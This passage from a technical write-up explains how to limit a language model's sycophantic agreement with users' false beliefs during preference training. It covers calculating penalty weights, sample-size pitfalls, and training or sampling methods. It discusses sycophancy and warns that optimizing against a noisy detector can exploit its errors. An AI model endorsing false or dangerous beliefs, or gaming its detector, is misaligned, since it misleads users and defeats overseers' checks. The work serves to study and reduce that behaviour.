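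Judy's uncertainty about where she is corresponds to the mix of prompts, which users determine, so a developer does not need to settle what she should believe. The projection should therefore change only the responses to each prompt. When filtering data, the developer can do this by using η = 0.52 and rescaling the weights within each prompt, so that every prompt keeps its original share. Penalizing agreement in the reward has the same effect, as long as the developer keeps drawing prompts in the original proportions.

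### Rare and severe failures

A yes-or-no indicator gives the same score to a model that agrees with a wrong date and one that agrees that a diabetic should stop taking insulin. Suppose the developer distinguishes harmless endorsements, with a severity of 1, from dangerous ones, with a severity of 10:

| Policy | No endorsement | Harmless | Dangerous | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.75 |
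| Trained policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 |
| Limit on the rate of endorsement | 70% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 0.98 |
| Limit on average severity | 65.5% | 30% | 4.5% | 0.75 |

Limiting the rate of endorsement to the base model's 30% reduces dangerous and harmless endorsements in the same proportion, so dangerous ones remain 50% more common than in the base model. Limiting average severity brings dangerous endorsements below their base rate, but only because the developer scored them ten times as high as harmless ones. The limit doesn't guarantee this result, because a policy with 7% dangerous and 5% harmless endorsements also has an average severity of 0.75. The projection wouldn't produce that policy, but imperfect training could, and the policy would still pass a test of average severity.

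Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, argue that limits on expected cost are inadequate when rare failures do serious harm. They propose a limit based on first-order stochastic dominance. For every level of severity, the new policy must be no more likely than a reference policy to produce a response at least that bad. If the base model is the reference in the example, at most 30% of responses may endorse the belief at all, and at most 5% may do so dangerously.

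These are two ordinary moment constraints, so with a few levels of severity, the projection can enforce dominance exactly. It applies one penalty to any endorsement and an additional one to dangerous endorsements. With a yes-or-no score, there is only one threshold to check, so dominance is the same as the no-increase constraint. The approach is therefore useful only if the developer can grade severity.

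For continuous scores, Chittepu and colleagues use an approximation. They rank each policy's responses by cost, from least to most harmful, and compare the two rankings position by position. They add up the gaps where the new policy does better and require the sum to reach a set amount. They acknowledge that meeting this requirement does not prove dominance, because positions where the new policy does worse do not count against it. A developer can give some positions more weight, for example by counting only the worst outcomes.

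They tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B against Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost. The starting model gave safe responses 55% of the time, and Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. Five weightings reached 94% to 97%, equal weights reached 92%, and a weighting concentrated on a single position reached 88%. The cost model that guided training also judged these responses. On a separate set of harmful prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the version that counted only the worst outcomes beat Safe RLHF 29% of the time and lost 25%. Its results varied by several points between training runs, so this lead is weak evidence of an advantage.

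The same version, which focuses on the worst outcomes, reduced their cost as intended. But its average cost was higher than that of Safe RLHF, and the reward model rated its responses as less helpful. Some of the weightings that counted all positions but emphasized the worst ones matched Safe RLHF in helpfulness.

A method can keep its average cost within a limit and still far exceed that limit in its worst cases. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested methods that limit expected cost, using simulated navigation tasks rather than language models, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. One method, CPO, had an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. Its caution on most episodes did not prevent the worst ones, and CPO also earned little reward.

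## Calculating the penalty weight from samples

After choosing a limit, the developer must find the penalty weight λ that enforces it. This takes a numerical search, except for a yes-or-no behavior on a single prompt, where λ has a closed form. Because the corrected policy is a known reweighting of the base model, the developer can predict the effect of any λ from one batch of scored responses instead of training a model for every trial value, which would be slow and expensive.

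### The dual function

Write J(π) for the preference-training objective, the average reward minus β times the divergence from the base model. The developer wants the policy with the highest J among those whose average A is at most c. For any λ ≥ 0, consider

J(π) + λ · (c − average of A under π)

For a policy that meets the limit, the second term is zero or positive. The maximum of this expression over all policies is therefore at least as high as the J of any complying policy. Finding the maximum is easy, because subtracting λ times the average of A is the same as training on the reward r − λA, and the maximum for a given reward is β · log Z. This gives the dual function

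D(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_y[ exp( (r(x,y) − λA(x,y)) / β ) ] ] + λc

where E_y averages over the base model's responses to a prompt and E_x averages over prompts. Every value of D is a ceiling on what a complying policy can achieve. If some policy scores strictly below the limit, the lowest ceiling equals the best achievable J, and the λ that gives it is the correct penalty weight.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) derived this formula for language models in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. The formula replaces a search over all policies with a search over one number. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) makes the same reduction and bounds how far errors in the estimated rewards can distort the result.

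The derivatives of D explain why the search is easy. Differentiating the logarithm produces a weighted average of A, and the weights are exactly those of the tilted policy π_λ:

D′(λ) = c − average of A under π_λ

D″(λ) = (1/β) · E_x[ variance of A under π_λ ]

The slope is the limit minus the predicted rate. The curvature is a variance, which cannot be negative, so the predicted rate can only fall as λ rises. If the trained policy breaks the limit, the developer looks for the λ at which the slope is zero. Binary search finds it by repeatedly testing the middle of an interval and discarding the half that cannot contain the answer.

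### The search on ten responses

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Draw K responses from the base model to each of N prompts.
2. Score every response once for reward and for the behavior.
3. For a trial λ, give each response the weight exp((r − λA)/β), divide by the total for its prompt, and calculate the weighted average of A on each prompt. Then average over prompts.
4. If the result is above the limit, raise λ. If it is below, lower λ. Repeat step 3 until λ settles.

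Dividing by each prompt's own total keeps the mix of prompts fixed. Only step 1 generates text with the language model, and the later steps reuse the stored scores.

This example uses β = 1, invented rewards, and two false-belief prompts with five sampled responses each. Three of the ten responses agree with the user, so the base rate is 30%, which the developer uses as the limit.

| Prompt | Agrees? | Reward | Weight at λ = 0 | Weight at λ = 0.825 |
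|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.0 | 0.429 | 0.306 |
| 1 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.260 | 0.186 |
| 1 | No | 1.0 | 0.158 | 0.257 |
| 1 | No | 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.156 |
| 1 | No | 0.0 | 0.058 | 0.095 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.216 | 0.108 |
| 2 | No | 1.5 | 0.357 | 0.406 |
| 2 | No | 1.0 | 0.216 | 0.246 |
| 2 | No | 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.149 |
| 2 | No | 0.0 | 0.080 | 0.091 |

Without a penalty, the agreeing responses have 69% of the weight on the first prompt and 22% on the second, an average of 45%. The developer searches between 0 and 4:

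| Trial λ | Predicted agreement | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3% | lower |
| 1 | 27.0% | lower |
| 0.5 | 35.8% | raise |
| 0.75 | 31.3% | raise |
| 0.875 | 29.1% | lower |
| 0.8125 | 30.2% | raise |

The search converges to λ = 0.825. Ten steps narrow the original interval to a width of 0.004. Using the curvature as well can be faster. At λ = 0 the predicted rate is 15.3 points too high and falls by 19.2 points per unit of λ, so dividing the first number by the second gives 0.79 in a single step.

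Khalifa and colleagues used an early version of this method, also reweighting one batch of samples from the original model. They reduced the squared gap between the weighted average and its target by gradient descent until it fell below 0.01. For a single rate, that tolerance allows a miss of up to 10 percentage points. A developer enforcing a behavioral limit should search further, since extra steps take almost no compute.

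### Responses missing from the sample

Reweighting can only move weight among responses the developer has drawn. Suppose the base model agrees 95% of the time on every prompt, and the developer draws 20 responses to each. All 20 will agree on about 36% of the prompts, and no penalty can change the weighted rate on those prompts. A limit of 30% then looks impossible to meet, although a large enough λ would meet it. With 128 responses per prompt, only about one prompt in 700 has this problem.

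In milder cases the search still finds an answer, but it sets λ too high to compensate for the prompts it cannot improve. Huang and colleagues observed this when they had fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially under strict limits. The number of prompts mattered less. With 128 responses per prompt, λ was stable after about 600 prompts.

An error in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the base model agrees only 1% of the time, but every agreeing response has a reward of 5 and every other response has 0. With β = 1, preference training raises agreement to 60%. If the developer draws 20 responses per prompt, 82% of prompts will have no agreeing response, and the predicted rate will be only about 16%. If the limit is 20%, the search returns λ = 0. The developer then trains without a penalty and gets a model that agrees 60% of the time, three times the limit.

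Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that this kind of reweighting needs roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the one that supplied the samples. To estimate the probability of an event, one computes the divergence using only the part of the target in which the event happens. Here the agreeing responses make up 1% of the base model's output, so the divergence is log 100, and the developer needs on the order of 100 responses per prompt. The divergence of the whole trained policy is only 2.1 nats, which would have suggested about 8 responses.

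Even a sample of 100 is only a threshold, and a comfortable margin requires more. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) quotes an error bound from Chatterjee and Diaconis in which one term halves only when the sample grows 16-fold.

A developer who already has the trained policy can draw responses from it instead. The weights are then exp(−ηA), and the function to minimize is

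E_x[ log E_y[ exp(−ηA(x,y)) ] ] + ηc

with E_y now averaging over the trained policy's responses. Huang and colleagues give an equivalent form for a model already trained on the reward. In the example, about 12 of every 20 responses would agree and 8 would not, so both kinds are easy to find, and reducing agreement from 60% to 20% takes η = 1.79. This version also needs no reward scores. Its limitation is that λ = βη is the right penalty for a new training run only if the first run came close to its theoretical optimum.

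### Small β and concentrated weights

A small β can make the estimate unreliable even when the sample contains every kind of response. With β = 0.1, the ten responses in the table give λ = 0.96, but that value depends almost entirely on two responses to the first prompt, the best one that agrees and the best one that doesn't. On the second prompt, one response has 99% of the weight.

The usual way to detect this is Kish's effective sample size, which simplifies to 1 / Σ w² when the weights sum to one. *balance* (2023), a Python package for weighting surveys, also reports it as a share of the original sample. With five responses per prompt, the effective sample sizes for the two prompts are 4.4 and 3.7 at β = 1, and 1.9 and 1.0 at β = 0.1.

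The divergence from the base model grows as β shrinks, and the required sample grows exponentially with that divergence. A policy 10 nats away would need about 22,000 base-model responses per prompt. Huang and colleagues recommend storing the scores so that a developer can recalculate λ for a smaller β without new responses, but the old sample may then be too small.

A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust λ, but λ can still be inaccurate when the effective sample size is high. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that the formula depends only on the weights of the samples drawn. It ignores the quantity being estimated, and it never falls below 1, however bad the estimate. In the example with 1% agreement, if none of the 20 responses to a prompt expresses agreement, all of them get equal weight. The effective sample size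 is then 20, the maximum, even though the sample contains none of the agreeing responses that make up 60% of the trained policy's output.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) offers a better diagnostic, a number k̂ that measures how heavy the tail of the largest weights is. When k̂ is above 0.5, the effective sample size is highly unreliable for unsmoothed weights. Smoothing the largest weights first keeps the effective sample size useful up to a k̂ of about 0.7, but it can't add responses that were never sampled. Another simple check is to double the number of responses per prompt and see whether λ changes.

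### Prompts unlike those in deployment

The ten-response search gives both prompts equal weight. Like the shared penalty for health and history, the resulting λ = 0.825 meets the limit only for the mix of prompts used to calculate it. If the developer knows that 80% of real prompts resemble the first, repeating the search with 80% of the weight on that prompt gives λ = 1.37.

Chittepu and colleagues take a more general precaution in Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, their method for steering a model without retraining it. They resample the calibration set 10,000 times, recalculate λ each time and use the 97.5th percentile, which takes about two minutes. They intend this to protect against a mismatch between calibration and deployment, but do not analyze it theoretically. Resampling guards against an unlucky draw of prompts, but it cannot represent a kind of prompt that is absent from the set,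 so it offers little protection if users apply a new form of pressure or raise a new subject.

### A bound on the error

Chittepu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in λ. Suppose that every reward lies between −R and R, every behavior score lies between −C and C, and the search runs from 0 to Λ. Let μ be the smallest curvature of the dual function on that interval. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε/μ of the true λ, where

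ε = 2C · √( 2 log(2(N+1)/δ) / N ) + C²Λ/(βN) + (C/√K) · (ρ + ρ²/2)

ρ = exp( 2(R + ΛC) / β )

The result requires ε/μ to be smaller than the distance from the true λ to either end of the interval. The first two terms shrink as the developer adds prompts, but the third shrinks only with more responses per prompt, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found in practice.

The third term also grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by β, and halving β squares ρ. With C = 1, R = 1, Λ = 2 and β = 1, ρ is 403, and reducing the third term to one percentage point would take about 67 trillion responses per prompt.

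These figures are far too pessimistic to use for planning. The proof assumes the worst possible weights, and it bounds the typical error on one prompt, much of which averages out over many prompts. The remaining error is the bias of a reweighted average, which Elvira and colleagues note typically shrinks like 1/K, faster than the 1/√K in the bound. The bound is more useful for identifying which changes make the estimate worse.

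Dividing by μ reflects a different difficulty, that of estimating λ when the behavior is rare under the corrected policy. The behavior's variance is then small, so the dual function is nearly flat and many values of λ fit the data almost equally well. In the ten-response example, an error of one percentage point in the predicted rate shifts λ by 0.06. If the rate were 1% on every prompt, the same error would shift λ by about 1. The rate changes little over that range of λ, so a developer should judge the result by the predicted rate, not by the precision of λ.

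### Tests on Llama and Qwen

Chittepu and colleagues tested the procedure on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate labels for the two. To calculate λ, they drew 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The final system generated 20 responses to each test prompt and returned the one with the highest reward − λ × cost.

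With a limit of −4 on the average cost, where lower is safer, the calculated weight for Llama was 0.6. Chittepu and colleagues report that smaller weights broke the limit and larger ones met it at a needless loss of helpfulness. They saw the same pattern in Qwen, with a limit of 0.8 and a weight of 2.0, and in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.2-3B they also varied the limit:

| Limit on average cost | Calculated λ | Measured average cost |
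|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | – |

The system met every limit for which the search found a weight, but the calculated weight is slightly larger than necessary. At a limit of −4, the measured cost is 0.13 below the limit, and interpolating between the rows suggests that a λ of about 0.42 would have been enough. The deliberately high percentile probably explains part of the difference. The selection rule may also contribute, since picking the best of 20 responses only approximates the tilted policy for which the theory holds.

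In the last rows, the limit is close to the lowest cost achievable with batches of 20 responses. Raising λ from 1.66 to 17.37 lowers the cost by only 0.14, because the system already chooses nearly the safest response in each batch. A larger batch would sometimes contain a safer one, so a limit of −5 may be unreachable with 20 responses but reachable by the same model with more.

The forecasts can also be accurate after retraining. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with eight different penalty weights and compared its safety score with the prediction each time. The prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval in six cases, and in the other two the model was slightly safer than predicted.

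These results all rely on learned scoring models to measure safety. When Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate Llama's selected responses from 1 to 10, its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.0. They attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across methods and weights, compared with 0.13 for a pair of public reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini seems to rate both as one general quality, which would make it miss gains in one that come with losses in the other.

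This explanation is plausible but incomplete. GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings rose with λ for three other methods, which apply the penalty token by token, so the judge can detect the penalty's effect in some cases. The selected responses may have differed too little for the judge to detect. In that case, the calculated weight met the limit on the cost score without making the responses noticeably safer.

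## Training or sampling from the corrected policy

Once the penalty weight is known, the developer still needs a way to generate text from the corrected policy. They can either train a network to approximate it or leave the model unchanged and filter its output.

### Reinforcement learning with the penalized reward

The most direct method is to repeat preference training with the penalized reward, r − λA. In each round, the current model answers a batch of prompts, and an algorithm such as PPO makes answers with a higher penalized reward more likely.

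A developer can also start from the trained policy. The reward is −λ for endorsing a false belief and 0 otherwise, and the KL term penalizes divergence from the trained policy. The optimum is the same corrected policy, and this version needs no reward model.

The starting point matters if training stops too soon. In the example with four responses, the base model agrees 30% of the time, which is also the limit. A run that starts there meets the limit before any training, so the developer also needs to check the average reward and the divergence from the base model, which should reach 0.059 nats. A run that starts from the trained policy begins at 46% agreement, and if it covers only half of the required change in log-odds, agreement is still 38%, above the limit.

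Reinforcement learning can also end far from the optimum of its own objective. Khalifa and colleagues used an earlier PPO method with a KL penalty to make GPT-2 write very positive text. Of 10,000 samples, 4,418 were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, and another 3,560 were copies of a second sentence. The reward was a yes-or-no score, so the ideal tilt would have multiplied the probability of every positive text by the same factor, keeping their relative frequencies unchanged. The repetition therefore came from the training, and the average reward did not reveal it.

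### Preference pairs labeled by the penalized reward

Huang and colleagues' method, MoCAN, avoids reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and calculates the penalized reward of each response. It then picks a winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference in penalized reward into a probability of winning, and trains the model on these artificial preferences with DPO.

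In the four-response example with β = 1, the penalty is λ = 0.69, and it changes the labels as follows:

| Pair | First response wins, no penalty | First response wins, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Long endorsement vs. correction | 77% | 63% |
| Long endorsement vs. evasion | 68% | 51% |
| Brief endorsement vs. correction | 45% | 29% |
| Long vs. brief endorsement | 80% | 80% |
| Evasion vs. correction | 61% | 61% |

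The long endorsement still usually beats the correction, because the penalty is only large enough to bring agreement back to 30%. Comparisons within each group are unchanged, so the labels preserve the proportions inside the groups.

The random choice of winner is essential because, if the developer always picked the response with the higher score, the labels would be the same whether the two scores were close or far apart. The best fit to such labels would push the losing response's probability toward zero relative to the winner's.

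The fine-tuning runs at eight penalty weights mentioned earlier were tests of MoCAN. Huang and colleagues started from a model called Alpaca, used a public dataset of about 27,000 training pairs, and limited a graded safety score instead of a rate of agreement. They based their predictions on 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each:

| λ | Predicted gain in safety score | Measured gain (95% interval) |
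|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The predictions are close to the measurements across the whole range. At the three largest weights, the midpoint of the measured interval is 0.1 to 0.2 points below the prediction, so training may fall slightly short when the limit is strict. The comparison covers only the average safety score, as judged by the same safety model that labeled the pairs. It does not test whether the rest of the distribution matches the ideal policy.

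Each model took about 15 hours to train on a single graphics processor. Huang and colleagues lacked the computing power to try larger models, so the result is early but promising.

MoCAN requires models that score reward and safety. Huang and colleagues offer a variant called PECAN for developers who have only human preference labels. PECAN trains one model only for helpfulness and another only for safety, then uses the log-ratio of each model's probabilities to the starting model's as a score. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to inaccurate log-ratios.

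### Imitating a weighted sample

Khalifa and colleagues use a third method, distributional policy gradient, which treats the tilted distribution as something to imitate. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a response y from a proposal distribution q, which is initially the original model.
2. Give it the weight P(y)/q(y), where P is the tilted distribution before rescaling.
3. Adjust the network to make y more likely, in proportion to its weight.
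4. If the network is now closer to the target than q is, use the network as the new proposal.

When the proposal is the trained policy, these weights are the survey weights from earlier, up to a constant factor. The developer again has to rescale them within each prompt. The original method generated text without prompts. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) extends it to prompted tasks such as translation, summarization and writing code.

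Korbak also shows that preference training with a KL penalty is a special case of matching a target distribution. Reinforcement learning and imitation measure the mismatch in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning reduces KL(π ‖ target), which penalizes dropped responses only lightly, while imitation reduces KL(target ‖ π), which penalizes them heavily. If the network can't match the target exactly, reinforcement learning is therefore more likely to lose variety, and imitation is more likely to leave some responses more common than they should be.

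The experiments by Khalifa and colleagues fit this pattern. They ran 17 tests, each requiring every text to contain a certain word or have a certain quality. PPO met the requirement slightly more often than imitation did, but imitation produced more varied texts and stayed closer to GPT-2.

Their best-known test of a limit on an average concerned gender. They started with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, and they aimed for 50%. Training raised the share to 36.7% (their text gives 35.6%). This multiplied the odds that a biography was about a woman by 7.3, compared with the factor of 12.5 needed to reach the target.

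Some of this shortfall may have arisen before training began. The search for the tilt weight tolerated an error of up to 10 percentage points, so if it approached 50% from below, the training target may have contained as few as 40% women. In that case, training would account for only about 3 of the 13 missing points. The result is therefore consistent with a network that followed an inaccurate tilt fairly well, though it is often taken as a reason to doubt that networks can follow a tilt.

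### Fixing the penalty or updating it during training

All three methods can use a penalty weight, λ, calculated in advance. The alternative is to adjust λ during training, raising it while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it when the model is below the limit. This is called primal-dual training because it updates the policy (the primal variable) and the penalty weight (the dual variable) together. Safe RLHF, the earlier method that limits average cost, works this way.

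An updated λ adjusts to the model's actual behavior. If the network follows the penalty less closely than the theory assumes, λ keeps rising until the measured rate meets the limit, whereas a fixed λ would leave the rate above it. However, λ and the policy can oscillate instead of converging, which Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) illustrate in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* with a model that has only two possible responses.

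In terms of agreement, their example has an agreeing response with a reward of 1 and another response with a reward of 0. The base model agrees 30% of the time, the limit is also 30%, and β is 0.05. The correct penalty is 1, which cancels the reward for agreeing and leaves the base model unchanged. Suppose that training starts from the base model with λ = 0. At each step, the log-odds of agreement change by 0.6 × (1 − λ − 0.05 × their distance from the base value), and λ changes by 0.6 times the excess over the limit:

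| Step | λ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.09 | 83% |
| 9 | 1.98 | 65% |
| 12 | 2.32 | 18% |
| 20 | 1.12 | 0.7% |

When λ reaches the correct value, agreement is still well above the limit, at 83%, so λ keeps rising to more than twice that value. Agreement then falls far below the limit before λ comes back down. The average over many steps can still be close to the right answer, but the developer releases the model from the last step.

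Li and colleagues reduce the oscillation by anticipating the next excess. If the excess was 20 percentage points at the previous step and is 15 now, their method updates λ as if it were 10, which is twice the current value minus the previous one. With this correction, the example settles at the right answer. They prove that an ideal policy converges at a geometric rate, and that a real network ends up near the best policy it can represent, within a distance that depends on the errors in its updates.

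They also tested the method on the Alpaca model that Huang and colleagues used. Their version satisfied the safety limit with a competitive reward, while the standard method ended up less safe. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, and smaller steps may prevent this. In the two-response example, the standard updates also settle once they are near the solution if the step size for λ is below about 0.24 instead of 0.6. The experiment supports using the new method with large steps but doesn't show that the standard method fails with small ones.

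A practical compromise is to start from the precomputed λ and update it slowly. In the two-response example, starting at λ = 1 leaves nothing to correct. Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so a λ that reacts strongly to each batch will mostly follow noise.

Updating λ until the policy meets the limit does not guarantee that it is the closest policy that does. If the network reduces agreement partly by becoming evasive or repetitive in ways the tilt would not cause, λ still stops changing because the rate meets the limit.

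### Redrawing responses

A developer can also sample from the corrected policy without further training. The system drafts a response from the trained policy and uses a detector to check whether the draft endorses a false belief. If it doesn't, the system keeps the draft. Otherwise, the system keeps it with probability exp(−η), or discards it and starts again. The kept drafts follow the corrected policy exactly if the detector is right.

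In the four-response example, the system keeps half of the agreeing drafts and 77% of drafts overall, so it needs 1.3 drafts per answer on average. This number rises steeply for more extreme corrections. For the policy that agrees 99.99% of the time, meeting a limit of 50% would take an average of 5,000 drafts per answer. The system also has to run the detector on every draft and, during use, recognize which beliefs are false.

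This procedure, called rejection sampling, works easily here because no draft has a weight above 1. If the developer starts from the base model instead, the weight is exp((r − λA)/β), and its maximum may be unknown or very large. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, propose choosing a cap anyway. The system accepts every draft whose weight exceeds the cap and accepts each of the others with probability proportional to its weight. The highest-weight responses are then too rare, but the probability of any event differs from its value under the target by at most the target's total probability of responses above the cap.

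A higher cap gives a more accurate result but discards more drafts. In one test, Eikema and colleagues sampled from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 11 by filtering draws from one with a mean of 10. The ratio of their probabilities has no maximum, but the error fell below 0.0001 while the sampler still accepted a quarter of the draws.

They also filtered text from a model already trained with distributional policy gradient. Training reduces the number of discarded drafts, and filtering corrects what training missed. Getting 50% female biographies would take 6.8 drafts per biography from the original GPT-2 model, but only 1.4 from the trained model, whose biographies were already 36.7% female.

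### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N reranking uses a fixed amount of compute, because the system always writes N drafts and returns the one with the highest penalized reward. The resulting distribution resembles an exponential tilt but is usually not the same. Reranking multiplies the probability of a response by roughly N · U^(N−1), where U is the share of responses that score no higher, while a tilt multiplies it by a constant times exp(r/β). Reranking therefore depends only on the order of the scores, while a tilt also depends on their size.

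*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for a single-step output with no ties, the two are identical only if the rewards have one particular distribution. In the notation used here, a response that outscores a share U of the others must have reward b + β(N−1) · log U, where b is the highest possible reward. With N = 4 and β = 1, for example, the median response must score 2.1 points below the best. There is no reason to expect the scores of real reward models to follow this curve.

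The difference can be large when there are only a few kinds of response. In the four-response example with β = 1, the correct penalty for the tilt is 0.69. After this penalty, the long endorsement still has the highest score, 0.69 against 0.64 for evasion. Best-of-N from the base model therefore returns a long endorsement whenever one of the drafts contains it:

| λ | Tilted policy | Best of 4 | Best of 20 |
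|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 30% | 59% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 29% | 18% | 0.1% |

With a slightly larger penalty, evasion scores highest, and best-of-20 selection almost never returns agreement. The jump is less abrupt when scores vary smoothly from response to response, which may be why best-of-20 selection worked well with Lagrangian Reward Augmentation. Even so, a λ calculated for the tilted policy may not suit best-of-N. It is safer to sample one of the drafts with probability proportional to exp((r − λA)/β), which approaches the tilted policy as N grows.

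Best-of-N also limits the output's divergence from the base model to log N − (N−1)/N, or 2.05 nats for 20 drafts. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilt approaches zero as texts get longer, but N has to grow exponentially with length. If the tilt diverges from the base model by 0.05 nats per token, a text of 200 tokens would need about 22,000 drafts. The proof also assumes that the reward is a sum of scores for neighboring steps in the text, but agreement with a belief usually depends on the whole response.

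### Guiding each token

Instead of waiting for a finished draft, a system can adjust the probability of each token as the model writes. The exact adjustment is

corrected probability of a token = trained probability × h(text with the token) / h(text so far)

where h is the average of exp(−ηA) over all the ways the trained policy might finish the text. For a yes-or-no A, it simplifies to

h = 1 − (1 − exp(−η)) × (probability that the finished response agrees)

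Suppose a response in the four-response example can begin with "Yes" or "Actually". The trained policy ends up agreeing 95% of the time after "Yes", 5% after "Actually" and 46% overall. With η = 0.69, h is 0.525 after "Yes", 0.975 after "Actually" and 0.769 before the first word. The system should therefore multiply the probability of "Yes" by 0.525/0.769 = 0.68 and that of "Actually" by 0.975/0.769 = 1.27. It has to make this correction at every token, because a response that begins "Yes, many people believe that" may still continue with "but it is false".

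h is hard to calculate exactly for a real language model. Balasundaram and Rameshwar derive the corresponding formula for a simplified model in which each step depends only on a short context, where h can be calculated by working backward from the end of the text. In a real language model, every token can depend on everything before it, so an exact calculation would have to cover every possible continuation. In practice, the developer trains a second model to estimate how likely an unfinished response is to end in agreement. Even small errors in these estimates can cause trouble, because errors in the same direction add up over hundreds of tokens.

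### Why trained networks fall short

A network trained toward the corrected policy faces the same difficulty, because to choose the next token correctly it has to learn, at least implicitly, where each possible beginning will lead. Khalifa and colleagues give the extreme case of a rule based on a hash function that allows only about half of all sentences. A hash function turns text into a number that looks random, so a model has almost no way of predicting whether the sentence it is writing will pass. The target is only 0.69 nats from the original model, yet learning it would be practically impossible. Redrawing until a sentence passes would take two drafts on average.

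Agreement is much more predictable than a hash, but the hash example still explains why a target can be hard to learn even when the divergence is small. How easily a network can learn the target depends on how early in the response the behavior becomes apparent.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether better training examples would close the gap. They generated a million texts with GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 4,100 of these. Every example came from the ideal distribution, so the weights could not explain any remaining gap. The model fitted held-out examples best when only 56% of its own texts contained the word. Training for longer raised the share but made the model memorize its examples. The shortfall could be due to the limits of a small network, a shortage of data, or both, and a larger model or sample might do better.

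Training can also fail because samples that satisfy the constraint are rare. GPT-2 used the word "Vampire" in about 9 texts out of 100,000, so a batch of 10,000 would contain only about one on average. Khalifa and colleagues found that updating the proposal during training made learning much faster, and that it helped more when the word was rarer. Rarity is less likely to explain the shortfall in female biographies, because a batch of 1,000 would have contained about 74 of them.

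Sometimes training ends too soon. In the 17 tests, the share of texts that met the requirement was still rising when Khalifa and colleagues stopped after 30,000 steps. A developer can check for this by plotting the share during training, and can check for an inaccurate tilt by comparing the final share with the share predicted from the weighted sample. If the share has leveled off below an accurate prediction, more steps are unlikely to help, and the developer can raise λ or filter the output.

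### Responses the model never writes

No tilt can create a response that the starting model never writes, because multiplying a probability of zero by any weight leaves it at zero. Eikema and colleagues show that raising the cap in their sampler lowers the bound on the error, but not below the total probability that the target gives to responses the proposal never produces.

Such gaps arise in practice because developers often exclude unlikely tokens. Huang and colleagues, for example, used a common setting that samples only from the most likely tokens at each step, up to a total probability of 90%. If a good correction starts with a token outside that set, it never appears in the sample, and changing λ cannot add it.

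Training can sometimes change the model in ways the tilt does not, because a network that learns from one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses it has never sampled. This may produce new corrections or new errors, and the calculation of λ accounts for neither. If the starting model has no good answer to a false belief, the developer has to supply one, for example by fine-tuning on written corrections or giving the model reference documents. This creates a new starting policy, so the developer has to recalculate λ.

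## When the behavior is measured wrongly

The calculations so far have used the true agreement indicator A. A developer has only a detector, such as a model judge, a small classifier or a probe on the model's activations, and every detector makes mistakes. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against a noisy detector risks exploiting its systematic errors. They add that users often imply a belief without stating it, which makes neutrality hard to distinguish from soft endorsement. Even if nothing exploits the detector, errors scattered evenly over the responses are enough to make the projection stop too early.

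### A detector that misses one case in five

Suppose the detector flags a share s of the responses that agree with a false belief (its sensitivity) and a share f of those that do not (its false-positive rate). Assume for now that, among responses with the same A, its errors do not depend on reward, style or subject.

The developer can only tilt against the flag. Before rescaling, a share s of the agreeing responses shrinks by the factor exp(−η), but only a share f of the others does. Therefore

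true odds of agreement after the tilt = true odds before × (1 − s + s · exp(−η)) / (1 − f + f · exp(−η))

For a perfect detector, with s = 1 and f = 0, the fraction reduces to exp(−η), as in the original derivation.

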